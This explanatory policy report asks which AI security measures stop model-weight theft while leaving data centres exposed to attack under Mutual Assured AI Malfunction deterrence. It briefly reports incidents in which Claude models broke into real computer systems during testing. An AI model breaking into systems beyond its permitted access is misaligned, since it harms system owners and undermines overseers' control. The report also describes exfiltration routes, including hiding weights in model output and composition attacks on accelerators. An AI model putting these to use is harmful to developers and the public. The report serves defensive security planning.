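# Which AI security measures stop model theft without shielding a site from attack

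## Why theft protection and exposure to attack can conflict

AI security measures protect AI projects against theft, in which an outsider or an employee copies a model without permission, and sabotage, in which someone disables or degrades the project by anything from quiet tampering to a missile strike. Most security planners want to prevent both. A smaller group of strategists wants to prevent theft but leave sabotage possible. They think peace between rival states may come to depend on each state's ability to disable the other's most dangerous AI project, so they want the data centres behind those projects to stay exposed to attack.

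Whether a site can be protected from model theft while remaining exposed to attack depends on what each security measure does. Encrypting a file makes it harder to steal but does nothing to stop a bomb. A concrete roof can help against a bomb but not a hacker, and many other measures offer some protection against both theft and attack.

### What a thief gains

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a data centre full of specialised chips repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model performs well, so they come to hold what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights, knows the model's general structure and can rent enough chips can run the model.

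RAND, an American research organisation, put weights at the centre of AI security in a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Their argument is mostly about cost. The computing, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive all end up in its weights. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while the team estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but that is a much smaller secret, and the team thought that a thief might work it out from the weights.

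Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that many of a deployed model's safeguards are in its weights, and that a modest amount of further training can remove them while leaving the model's abilities intact. A clever prompt can get a public chatbot to lapse temporarily, but someone who steals the weights can make a permanently unrestricted version and distribute it. The paper adds that a successful theft between states could wipe out years of technological advantage and make an AI race worse.

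Theft of this kind leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. The victim also can't take the copy back. By 2024 a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice. RAND's team cited leaks at Meta and at the French company Mistral. The defender's main natural advantage is that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and an alert security team has a fair chance of noticing that much data leaving.

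### Five levels of protection

RAND's team sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then defined a security level for each class. They wanted to give companies and governments a common way to measure security. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attack that it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones who attack at random |
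| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Leading criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best | The most capable states, on the handful of targets that matter most to them |

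*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at the top security level, SL5, as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that drafted the standard, wants AI companies to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029.

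The upper levels are also less certain than the numbering suggests. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. It is safer to read SL4 and SL5 as goals than as measured properties.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

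The wish to keep data centres exposed comes from a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name modelled on the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, set out the theory in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. A state that alone possessed it might quickly develop weapons that no rival could match, and might even cancel out its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not stake their survival on that state's promises of good behaviour. They would also have to fear that it would lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. Either fear gives rivals a strong motive to stop the project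 before it succeeds. They also have the means to do so, because AI development at this scale needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide and defend. A government that foresees this has good reason not to seek dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and were more specific about what they want to deter. Their main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. They expect this to take months or years to reach superintelligence, long enough for a rival to intervene. They also play down the parallel with nuclear deterrence, which rests on the threat to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's project because the project looks dangerous, even if the rival hasn't attacked anyone.

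The original proposal ranks the possible interventions from mild to severe. The mildest is espionage, in which intelligence services find out what the rival is building and how far along it is. Next is covert sabotage, in which agents or hackers degrade the work. If that fails, a state can disrupt the project with open cyberattacks, and after that it can strike the data centre itself. The most severe intervention is wider hostilities, which extend to targets unrelated to AI. The ranking is meant to let states signal alarm early and with little effort, so that neither side jumps to the more severe measures by surprise.

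The ladder counts weight theft among the covert acts, even though a theft breaks nothing. An unsigned reply beneath the essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that a rival's project is threatening because of the gap in capability between the two states, and that a stolen model narrows the gap. The essay's writers, Wildeford and Delaney, are critics of the scheme. They judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind.

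But they mainly doubt that MAIM would deter anyone. They argue that AI progress has no unmistakable moment, comparable to a missile launch, that would prompt a rival to act. An attack on a data centre might bring massive retaliation, so the threat to carry one out may not be credible. The attack might also fail to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics wrongly hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear retaliation. That works for some of the objections, such as the difficulty of proving who carried out an attack, because pre-emption does not require proof. It does much less to answer the objection that an attack might fail. A threat to disable a project deters only to the extent that the project is likely to stay disabled, and fortification makes that less likely.

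### Locked files in unfortified buildings

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep the weights of dangerous models from terrorists and other rogue actors, an aim they call nonproliferation. Their strategy therefore calls for well-guarded files inside poorly defended buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening buildings in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had earlier hoped that states would reach understandings against fortification. They also doubted that companies could keep a determined state from getting the files at all.

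On RAND's scale, SL3 should stop well-resourced terrorist groups, while intelligence agencies appear only at SL4 and SL5. So a developer could keep terrorists out and remain vulnerable to a rival state's spies. If the spies steal a model and their state guards its copy badly, terrorists can take the model from there. Keeping weights from terrorists therefore requires some protection against states as well, though nobody has worked out how much.

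Theft protection and exposure to attack conflict directly at SL5, the highest security level, because the sites with the strongest case for SL5 are also the ones that most need to stay exposed for MAIM to work. Thiergart and colleagues name an AI company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5, and Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to be able to interrupt that research.

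Many people reject the premise that sites should stay exposed. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) want governments to spread data centres out and treat them as critical infrastructure, while Gekker and colleagues call for a national strategy to deter sabotage as well as theft. Sorting the measures is useful to them too, because it shows what each one protects against.

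### A lost copy and a lost data centre

Suppose a developer runs its best model at one large site and keeps an encrypted backup of the weights in a vault some distance away. If a thief copies the weights, the site keeps running and the backup is untouched. The developer loses only its monopoly on the model, but it can never get that back. If a missile destroys the site instead, nobody else gains the model and the backup survives, but the developer loses its chips, power supply and cooling. Until it replaces them, it can't train a successor or run the model at any significant scale.

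A strike removes computing capacity, but it erases the model only if every copy was in the building. That is unlikely at a competent developer, because RAND lists backup and recovery tools among the measures for its lowest security level.

This is why critics wonder what a strike would achieve. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training runs to another one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and that powerful states could hold up the supply of the best chips for months or years. These claims are compatible, because a strike delays the victim by an amount that depends on how much spare capacity it has elsewhere. Neither side gives a figure for that capacity.

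Gaining time may be enough for MAIM's purposes. An intelligence recursion needs thousands of copies of a model working at once in a data centre, so stored weights alone cannot sustain one. A state that fears a recursion can therefore accept that the weights will survive, as long as the machines stop. But if it feared that a few copies of the model on modest hardware could already do great harm, a strike would come too late to help, and only theft protection would still matter.

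Every extra copy of a model's weights is one more thing to steal, and RAND's team considers it critical to confine the weights to a limited number of closely monitored systems. A developer that follows this advice is better protected against theft but slightly more exposed to a strike, because with fewer copies it is more likely to lose them all. A single well-encrypted backup is enough to undo most of this effect, though, so relying on the effect would be a mistake.

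### Confidentiality and availability

Theft harms what security engineers call confidentiality, which means that people without permission cannot read the information. Strikes harm availability, which means that the system works when its owner needs it. Much covert sabotage attacks integrity, which means that nobody has secretly altered the system.

Nevo and colleagues limited their RAND report to protecting the confidentiality of model weights against theft, copying or mimicry, and left the protection of integrity and availability to others. Their scale therefore grades only how hard a model is to steal, so a data centre could meet every SL5 requirement and still have a roof that would not stop a small bomb.

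At SL5, the highest security level, protecting against theft can make a site less resilient to attack. One SL5 measure is to put security firmly ahead of availability. In RAND's example, when a completely isolated network has a critical fault, staff may not connect an outside device to diagnose it, even if this prolongs the outage. A developer who follows that rule gives up some resilience for some secrecy, which should be compatible with MAIM.

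But protection against theft is only partly separate from protection against attack. Theft overlaps much less with missile strikes, which don't require access to a site's computers, than with covert sabotage. An intruder with stolen credentials, or a bribed employee, may be able to damage a model as easily as copy it, so the controls that stop copying will often stop damage too. MAIM's escalation ladder also includes weight theft, so perfect protection against state thieves would remove part of one step on the ladder even if it had no other effect.

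The meaning of SL5 has also shifted since 2024. Thiergart and colleagues took the name from RAND but list confidentiality, integrity and availability together as the objectives of their standard. Their requirements for buildings draw on ICD 705, the American government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Which of those rules apply depends on whether the developer gives priority to theft of weights and encryption keys or to a longer list of threats that also includes sabotage. Two sites could therefore both aim at SL5 but differ in how hard they are to disable, so a government that agreed to let its rival build "to SL5" would need to ask which version the rival meant.

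## How to test whether a measure blocks theft, attack or both

A label such as SL5 does not settle what a particular wall, lock or chip does for a site. To find out, a planner has to take the measures one at a time and work out what each changes for a thief and for an attacker, meaning here someone who wants to strike the site. The steps are:

1. Name the asset that the measure protects: the secrecy of the weights or the running of the site.
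2. Name the route that it closes: remote intrusion, an insider, someone physically close to the machines, or a weapon from a distance.
3. Estimate how much it changes the chance of theft.
4. Estimate how much it changes the effort that a strike needs.
5. Estimate how much it changes the time that repairs take after a strike.
6. Ask whether the owner would still buy it if there were no thief, and whether the owner would still buy it if there were no attacker.

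The three estimates determine the measure's class. A theft-only measure lowers the chance of theft but leaves strike effort and repair time roughly unchanged. A strike-only measure makes a strike harder or repairs quicker but does nothing against theft. A dual-effect measure does both to some degree. Someone who wants sites to stay exposed to attack can accept theft-only measures fairly easily and will object to strike-only ones, but most of the argument will be about dual-effect measures.

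### The asset and the route

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets minimum security rules for the US government's most sensitive computers. It already takes the first step in *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), which marks whether each required measure serves confidentiality, integrity, availability or some combination. It lists emergency power under availability alone, control over who can get at printers and screens under confidentiality alone, and control over who can enter the building under all three.

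CNSS also rates each system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, instead of applying the highest of the three ratings to everything. A system can therefore rate high for confidentiality and low for availability, and the rules don't require emergency power at the low availability rating. A site with those ratings would be close to what MAIM needs, though CNSS didn't design the ratings for that purpose. The markings alone can't identify which measures shield a site from attack, because availability covers floods, fires and power cuts as well as bombs. For example, a sprinkler and a blast wall would get the same mark.

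Identifying the route a measure blocks helps show whether it prevents theft, attack or both. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories, including stolen passwords, tampered supplies, bribery and military takeover. Most involve a remote intruder, an insider or someone who gets physically close. A measure that works only against weapons launched from a distance does not prevent theft, because those weapons can't steal weights. A measure against people who get close is harder to classify, since it may stop someone carrying a bomb as well as someone carrying a hard drive.

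### Estimating the changes

RAND's experts scored how feasible each method of theft was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score covers a single operation against an average technology company with basic SL1 protection, and an operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't get a copy. The scores are therefore not probabilities of losing the weights, but they are a reasonable starting point for step 3.

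A determined state will also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give the thief a 65% chance of getting the weights. A measure that halves the chance per attempt lowers that 65% only to 40%.

The estimate depends on what other methods the thief could use and on who the thief is. RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack does not protect against the others, so even a perfect lock on the server room does little to stop a bribed engineer with a network login. The experts thought that eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for state-level operations, so blocking those eight would probably not help a developer that fears only criminals.

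For step 4, a simple yardstick is the number of weapons an attacker needs to be fairly sure of disabling the site. The planner should separately note effects that this count misses. For example, a thicker roof might force the attacker to use a rarer weapon but not more of them.

Repair time has its own step because a strike only causes delay. A measure counts at step 5 if it helps the owner rebuild faster or move the work elsewhere, the two ways to recover from a strike that Wildeford and Delaney pointed out, even if it doesn't protect any machines.

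Step 6 checks the estimates against an owner's reasons for buying the measure. An owner buys encryption for weights because of thieves, and an anti-missile battery because of attackers. If the owner would buy the measure against either threat alone, it is probably dual-effect. But owners also buy some measures for reasons unrelated to either threat. A data centre would want backup generators for ordinary power cuts, for example. Generators can still keep a site running after a strike on its power supply, and they don't stop a thief, so their effect is strike-only.

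The estimated effects should determine a measure's class, even when the owner's reasons for it suggest a different one. The reasons still matter because they show what the owner would lose by giving the measure up. For example, asking a rival government to do without generators is a bigger request than asking it to do without missile batteries.

### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that one weapon has an 80% chance of disabling a data hall and the attacker wants at least a 95% chance of success. The attacker then needs two weapons. The hall survives only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the attacker succeeds 96% of the time.

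More generally, let p be the chance that one weapon disables the hall. If weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The attacker rounds up, since nobody can fire part of a weapon. For p = 0.8 the formula gives 1.86, which means two weapons.

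If the owner encrypts the weights, p is still 0.8 and the attacker still needs two weapons. If the owner instead installs air defence that stops 70% of incoming weapons, p falls to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The formula then gives 10.9, so the attacker needs 11.

Now take away the air defence and spread the work over five equal sites. Assume that the attacker must disable all five, because any survivor could carry on the project. Two weapons per site would give a 96% chance at each, but only 0.96^5, or about 82%, of disabling all of them. For a 95% chance overall, the attacker needs a chance of 0.95^(1/5), or about 99%, at every site. The number of weapons per site becomes

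n = ln(1 − 0.95^(1/5)) / ln(1 − p)

which is 2.85 for p = 0.8. That means three weapons per site and 15 in all.

The formula comes from missile defence. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) uses it to calculate how many interceptors a defender must fire at each incoming warhead to be confident of stopping them all. Here the attacker's weapons take the place of interceptors, and sites take the place of warheads.

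The counts depend on the 95% target, which is arbitrary, but the ratio between them before rounding does not. Air defence at a single site multiplies the unrounded number of weapons needed by 5.9, whether the attacker wants an 80% or a 99% chance of success. A planner can therefore compare measures at that site without knowing how much confidence a rival would demand. Unrounded figures are also better for judging small changes. A measure that lowers p from 0.80 to 0.78 leaves the rounded count at two, but one more percentage point raises it to three.

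The assumed quality of the air defence matters much more. Wilkening reported that designers in the 1990s expected each interceptor to have an 80 to 85% chance of destroying its target. In the 1991 Gulf War, each American Patriot interceptor apparently had a 9 to 25% chance, and possibly less. If the data hall's air defence fired one interceptor at each weapon and stopped 25% of them, p would be 0.6 and the attacker would need four weapons instead of 11.

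Independence is a weak assumption too. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) made this kind of calculation for a Soviet attack on American missile silos. On paper, one warhead had a 63% chance of destroying a silo and two had an 86% chance. With a more plausible missile reliability of 75%, the chance for two warheads fell to 72%. Some errors also affect many warheads at once. If planners have misjudged the position of one silo, they have probably misjudged its neighbours in the same direction, and firing more warheads won't average out the error.

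Wilkening's model can account for such shared failures. If there is a 10% chance of a fault that makes every weapon fail together, no number of weapons can give the attacker a 95% chance of success. The simple formula therefore tends to understate what the attacker needs.

Bunn and Tsipis concluded that this kind of uncertainty itself deters a first strike, because a government considering one has to weigh the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one. The same uncertainty weakens MAIM, which depends on a believable threat to strike. The problem should be smaller for an ordinary data hall, which is a much softer target than a silo, but it grows as the owner adds protection.

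### Where the test goes wrong

A measure's name or stated purpose can be misleading about what it blocks. The construction rules for the rooms that house SL5 systems call for unbroken walls, soundproofing and radio shielding, and they forbid windows except where safety codes require them. These features keep intruders out and signals in, but the rules set no standard for blast resistance, even though Thiergart and colleagues call the rooms "physically hardened environments". Conversely, burying a data hall would make it harder to strike, even if the owner described the work as protection against spies.

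The test should also account for repair time, as well as the number of weapons needed to disable a site. If the single hall without air defence takes a year to repair, two weapons give the attacker a good chance of causing a year's delay. If the owner stocks spare parts that cut repairs to three months, the attacker has to disable the hall four times to keep it shut for the year. The arithmetic is the same as for four separate sites. To have a 95% chance that all four strikes succeed, the attacker needs three weapons for each, or 12 in all. The spare parts don't stop any weapons, but they raise the number the attacker needs by slightly more than the air defence did. Four strikes over a year also give the victim more chances to retaliate.

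Protection against theft can slow repairs after an attack. Under the draft SL5 standard, outside technicians may enter the protected rooms only with a continuous escort who holds the highest internal clearance. After a strike, a site might need hundreds of technicians but have only a few dozen people cleared to escort them. The rule would then prolong the outage, which might suit someone who wants the site to stay vulnerable.

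Testing each measure separately misses their combined effect. Air defence adds nine weapons to the number an attacker needs against a single site. If the owner already has five sites and gives each its own air defence, the total rises from 15 to 85, or 17 per site. Two governments could approve dispersal and air defence in separate talks, each as a moderate change, and end up with a project that neither could realistically disable.

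How well a measure prevents theft can also depend on the other measures in place. Encrypting the weights achieves little if the thief can take the key from the same server. Partly for this reason, RAND built its security levels by repeatedly consulting experts on how measures interact and where one should back up another, rather than by adding up scores.

A measure against theft can undo a measure against attack. Thiergart and colleagues propose confining each weight enclave (the isolated part of a network that runs systems with direct access to protected weights) to a single building and limiting how much data can leave it. They acknowledge that this may make it impractical to train a model across distant sites. A developer that had planned to spread a training run over five sites might then have to use one, which in the worked example would lower the number of weapons an attacker would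 need from 15 to two.

The last mistake is to treat all sabotage as strikes. Steps 4 and 5 cover only strikes, so a measure classed as theft-only may still block the covert sabotage and cyberattacks that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put before strikes on their ladder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if leading projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most mental work.) A government could therefore approve only measures classed as theft-only and still leave its rival with no option short of a missile strike.

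## Encryption, isolated networks and vetted staff

In the worked example, encrypting the weights did not change the number of weapons an attacker needed. The same is true of most measures that developers use against theft. They protect the weights file, the computers that can read it and the people who can reach those computers, but an attacker can fire a missile at the site without getting past any of these protections. These measures are usually easy to classify, so most of the work is finding out which thieves each one stops. A few also make repairs slower or faster, often unintentionally.

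### Encryption and the key

Encryption scrambles data with a secret number called a key, and only someone with the key can unscramble it. A developer can encrypt weights while they sit on a disk, travel between machines and, with special hardware, while a chip is using them.

Encrypting stored weights stops a thief who takes a disk or copies a backup. Nobody can realistically guess a modern cipher's key, so the thief has to steal it too. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to keep keys in dedicated hardware that the rest of the computer cannot read. A developer can also split a key between two people so that neither can use it alone.

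An encryption key is harder to guard than the weights in one respect, because it is so small. A typical key has 256 bits, so an employee could write it on a slip of paper. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key to decrypt them.

The draft SL5 standard requires data moving between buildings to pass through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. But Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether several such devices in series could protect a long-distance line from the most capable states.

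Encryption helps protect a model from theft but doesn't protect the site from attack. If it affects repair time, it tends to make repairs take longer. An owner who kept the only copy of the key in the destroyed building can't open an encrypted backup stored elsewhere. A sensible owner avoids this by keeping a second copy of the key at another location, but that copy gives thieves another target.

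### Confidential computing

A chip has to decrypt a model's weights before using them, because the methods for computing with encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model. In an ordinary data centre, the specialised AI chips (accelerators) take their instructions from a general-purpose computer called the host. Anyone who controls the host, including an intruder or the staff of a cloud company that rents out the machines, can read the accelerators' memory.

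This matters because developers often run their models on other companies' hardware. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its computing suppliers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of safety commitments, to withstand corporate spies at the companies that host its weights. The essay argues that it probably couldn't.

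Confidential computing is meant to take the host out of the picture. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want for SL5, it works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each accelerator. This is the root of trust, on which every later step relies.
2. When the accelerator starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and records exactly what it loaded.
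3. It signs that record with its secret key and sends the result to whoever holds the weights. This step, called attestation, shows the holder that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware.
4. The holder sends the weights in encrypted form.
5. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory and only then decrypts the weights. It encrypts any results before it lets the host back in.
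6. Large models run on many accelerators at once, so the chips also encrypt everything they send each other.

If all of these protections work, a thief who has taken over the host sees only encrypted data, as does a dishonest administrator or someone who taps the cables between chips.

The SL5 draft calls for protection built into the accelerator itself, which current accelerators don't fully provide. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can't control their memory isolation or verify code on their own. Both functions depend on a protected area in the host's main processor, so a thief who breaks that processor's protection may get through to the accelerator as well. Anthropic's white paper on confidential computing for running models describes two possible designs, one that relies on the processor in this way and one that builds the protection into the accelerator.

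Commercial suppliers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models, so they don't promise to stop someone who can get at the hardware. That is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, but physical attacks are one of the main worries at SL5, since a top state could recruit a technician or intercept a delivery. The draft therefore calls for tamper protection around every part of a chip that holds readable data.

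Another gap is that an accelerator may refuse any single operation that would leak weights, but a hostile host might still leak them by running permitted operations in a particular sequence. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current products have no mechanism against it. They mention two possible remedies. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator's firmware checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, a developer could allow only large, pre-built blocks of code that it has checked both separately and in combination. This would not require the chipmaker's help, but it would make the software more complicated.

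Chipmakers need years of notice because they have to design these features in before a chip goes into production. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. Gekker and colleagues doubt that current confidential computing could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. They propose a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computation inside its own casing and accept only a few kinds of request. It would have no general-purpose software for an intruder to take over.

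Confidential computing also protects only against theft, and it can affect repairs after an attack. If an enclave accepts only accelerators with special security features, the operator can't replace destroyed ones with whatever is on the market. The SL5 draft also permits chips that erase their secrets when they detect tampering, and a near miss might trigger the erasure in chips that would otherwise have survived.

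The supply-chain rules for the hardware, by contrast, can also help a site recover from attack. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to buy critical parts from several suppliers where they can, partly so that a thief who corrupts one supplier doesn't reach everything. An owner with several suppliers can also get spare parts sooner after a strike, so supplier diversity is a dual-effect measure, though probably a weak one while so few companies make leading accelerators.

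### Isolated networks

The SL5 draft puts a developer's whole network for building and using its most sensitive models behind an air gap, meaning that the network has no connection to the outside world. The weight enclaves inside that network are also cut off from the rest of it. A remote hacker who stole an employee's password could not reach the network to log in.

Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in a weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues even forbid interactive programming there, in which a researcher types commands and sees the results immediately. This would be a heavy burden if all research took place in the enclave, so the draft lets AI models run their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

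An isolated network still has to take in training data and other files from outside, and some may carry hidden instructions or examples meant to corrupt a model. Under the draft, developers would hold all such material in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people would review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to make this screening reliable against a sophisticated adversary.

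Isolation also fails through ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during testing. The models had reached the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. Although the incidents didn't involve systems that store model weights, an air gap around those systems has to rule out the same kind of error, which is easier to do by leaving out the network cable than by relying on a software setting.

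A thief could still get a person or device into the building, or pick up signals from outside it, which is why the SL5 draft also calls for shielded rooms. A developer that sells access to a model also has to run a copy where customers' requests can reach it. That copy may be easier to steal, and a thief who can't get into the isolated network will try it instead. The air gap therefore protects best when the model is used only for internal research.

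None of this alters what a strike needs, so an air gap is theft-only, though it also blocks many remote cyberattacks.

### A limit on outgoing data

Even an enclave has to send out results. The SL5 draft sets a physical limit on how fast data can leave it, so that a thief who has defeated every other control still can't get the weights out in a useful time. The limit is in hardware, so an intruder can't raise it by taking over the software, and it works even if no one notices the theft.

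The arithmetic is simple. If a model has N parameters (its individual weights) and each takes up b bytes, the time to send them all at r bits per second is

t = 8 × N × b / r

because a byte is eight bits. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, a fast connection but not an exotic one, the weights leave in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit per second they take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

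A thief might shrink the file first. Many models still work reasonably well at half a byte per parameter, which cuts the transfer time by a factor of four.

| Outgoing limit | Time at two bytes per parameter | Time at half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
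| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

These times assume that the thief has the whole connection. Legitimate traffic would normally use some of it, which would slow the theft. But the limit applies to each enclave separately, so a thief who has got into five enclaves holding the same model can copy a fifth of the file from each, which cuts the time from 185 days to 37.

The lowest workable limit depends on how much data the developer needs to send out. If each token of text takes two bytes and each running copy of the model produces 50 tokens per second, a limit of 1 megabit per second has room for 1,250 copies. An intelligence recursion is the project that most needs a tight limit, but one with 10,000 copies would need 8 megabits per second, which is enough to send out the uncompressed weights in 23 days. To reduce the data sent out, Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving the systems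 that need the most data into the enclave, or removing the model's working notes before sending an answer. They also suggest sending out only a broad plan for each experiment and having less capable models outside the enclave carry it out.

A thief could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that outgoing text is what the model would really have produced, which would leave little room for hidden data. The aim is to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, which would help take a site from SL3 to SL4.

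Delay is useful even if the theft eventually succeeds, because models become outdated. A separate RAND report on the methods behind AI models estimates that improvements in those methods multiply effective computing power by roughly three each year. At that rate, 185 days of progress multiply it by about 1.7, before any gain from new chips.

But those methods are themselves worth stealing, and a limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect them, because a thief needs only a few pages of text. RAND notes that they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a 2023 case in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

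The limit on how much data the connection can carry protects against theft but does not shield the site from attack. It slightly inconveniences an owner who wants to move a model out of danger, because anything too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted disks.

### Vetted staff and two-person rules

Some people need access to the weights to do their jobs, and a thief who recruits one of them can bypass many of the defences. Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which base the scrutiny of employees on what they can access. Everyone fills in a background disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances.

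| Level | Background checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | Standard confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and further checks | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and referees as well | Notice of travel; acceptance of two-person approval |
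| SenL-5 | Verified interviews, as at SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Monitoring also increases with each level, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits to close observation of everything a SenL-5 custodian does on the most sensitive systems.

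The draft also sets a two-person rule, under which two authorised people, at least one of them at SenL-5, must approve any operation on protected weights. A developer can enforce this by splitting the necessary key between them.

As an illustration, suppose 50 employees can each reach the weights and each has a 1% chance of agreeing to help a foreign state. The chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If every access takes two people, the state needs at least two willing employees, and the chance of that is about 9%. Cutting the number of employees with access from 50 to 20 lowers the chance to 18% without the two-person rule and 1.7% with it. The two-person rule and a short access list therefore work well together.

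The calculation treats each employee's loyalty as independent of everyone else's, so it overstates the protection the rule provides. A state that has recruited one engineer can ask that engineer who else has debts or a grievance. Rotating the pairs helps, since two dishonest custodians then have to wait until they are on duty together. The rule also depends on the second person paying attention, because someone who approves every request without reading it adds no protection.

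According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, monitoring techniques that work on office networks may not cope with the volume of data that AI systems move in a data centre. Operators may also hesitate to shut down a suspicious system, because idle computing time is expensive.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes autonomous AI agents as insiders because they act with the access that people give them. Background checks don't work on agents, so a developer has to restrict what they can reach and monitor what they do.

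Vetting, monitoring and two-person approval protect against theft but not against a strike on the site. They can also lengthen an outage, because a developer that loses several of its few custodians must vet their replacements.

### Where companies need a government

A private employer can ask applicants about their past, but it can't search government intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but doubt they are enough against the attackers they have in mind. They say a government could help by giving developers classified contracts, sharing information with them or passing new laws. They are also unsure how well a company could check foreign employees, and whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois allow the monitoring they want.

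Hardware raises similar problems. The US National Security Agency certifies a class of network encryption devices above the commercial standard, but only the government and its contractors can get them. Access to the Pentagon's programme of trusted chip factories is similarly restricted. Companies would also certify their own secure rooms under the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how reliable that would be compared with government inspection.

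Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to fill such gaps in hardware, software, staffing and buildings. The programme is meant to protect against sabotage as well as theft, so it combines vetting and encryption with facility security. A government that wanted its sites to stay exposed to attack would first have to separate these measures.

### What developers have in place

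Anthropic's current defences grew out of the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) package it introduced in May 2025. Anthropic described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They included two-person approval for access to weights, a list of programs that company computers may run, and a preliminary limit on outgoing bandwidth.

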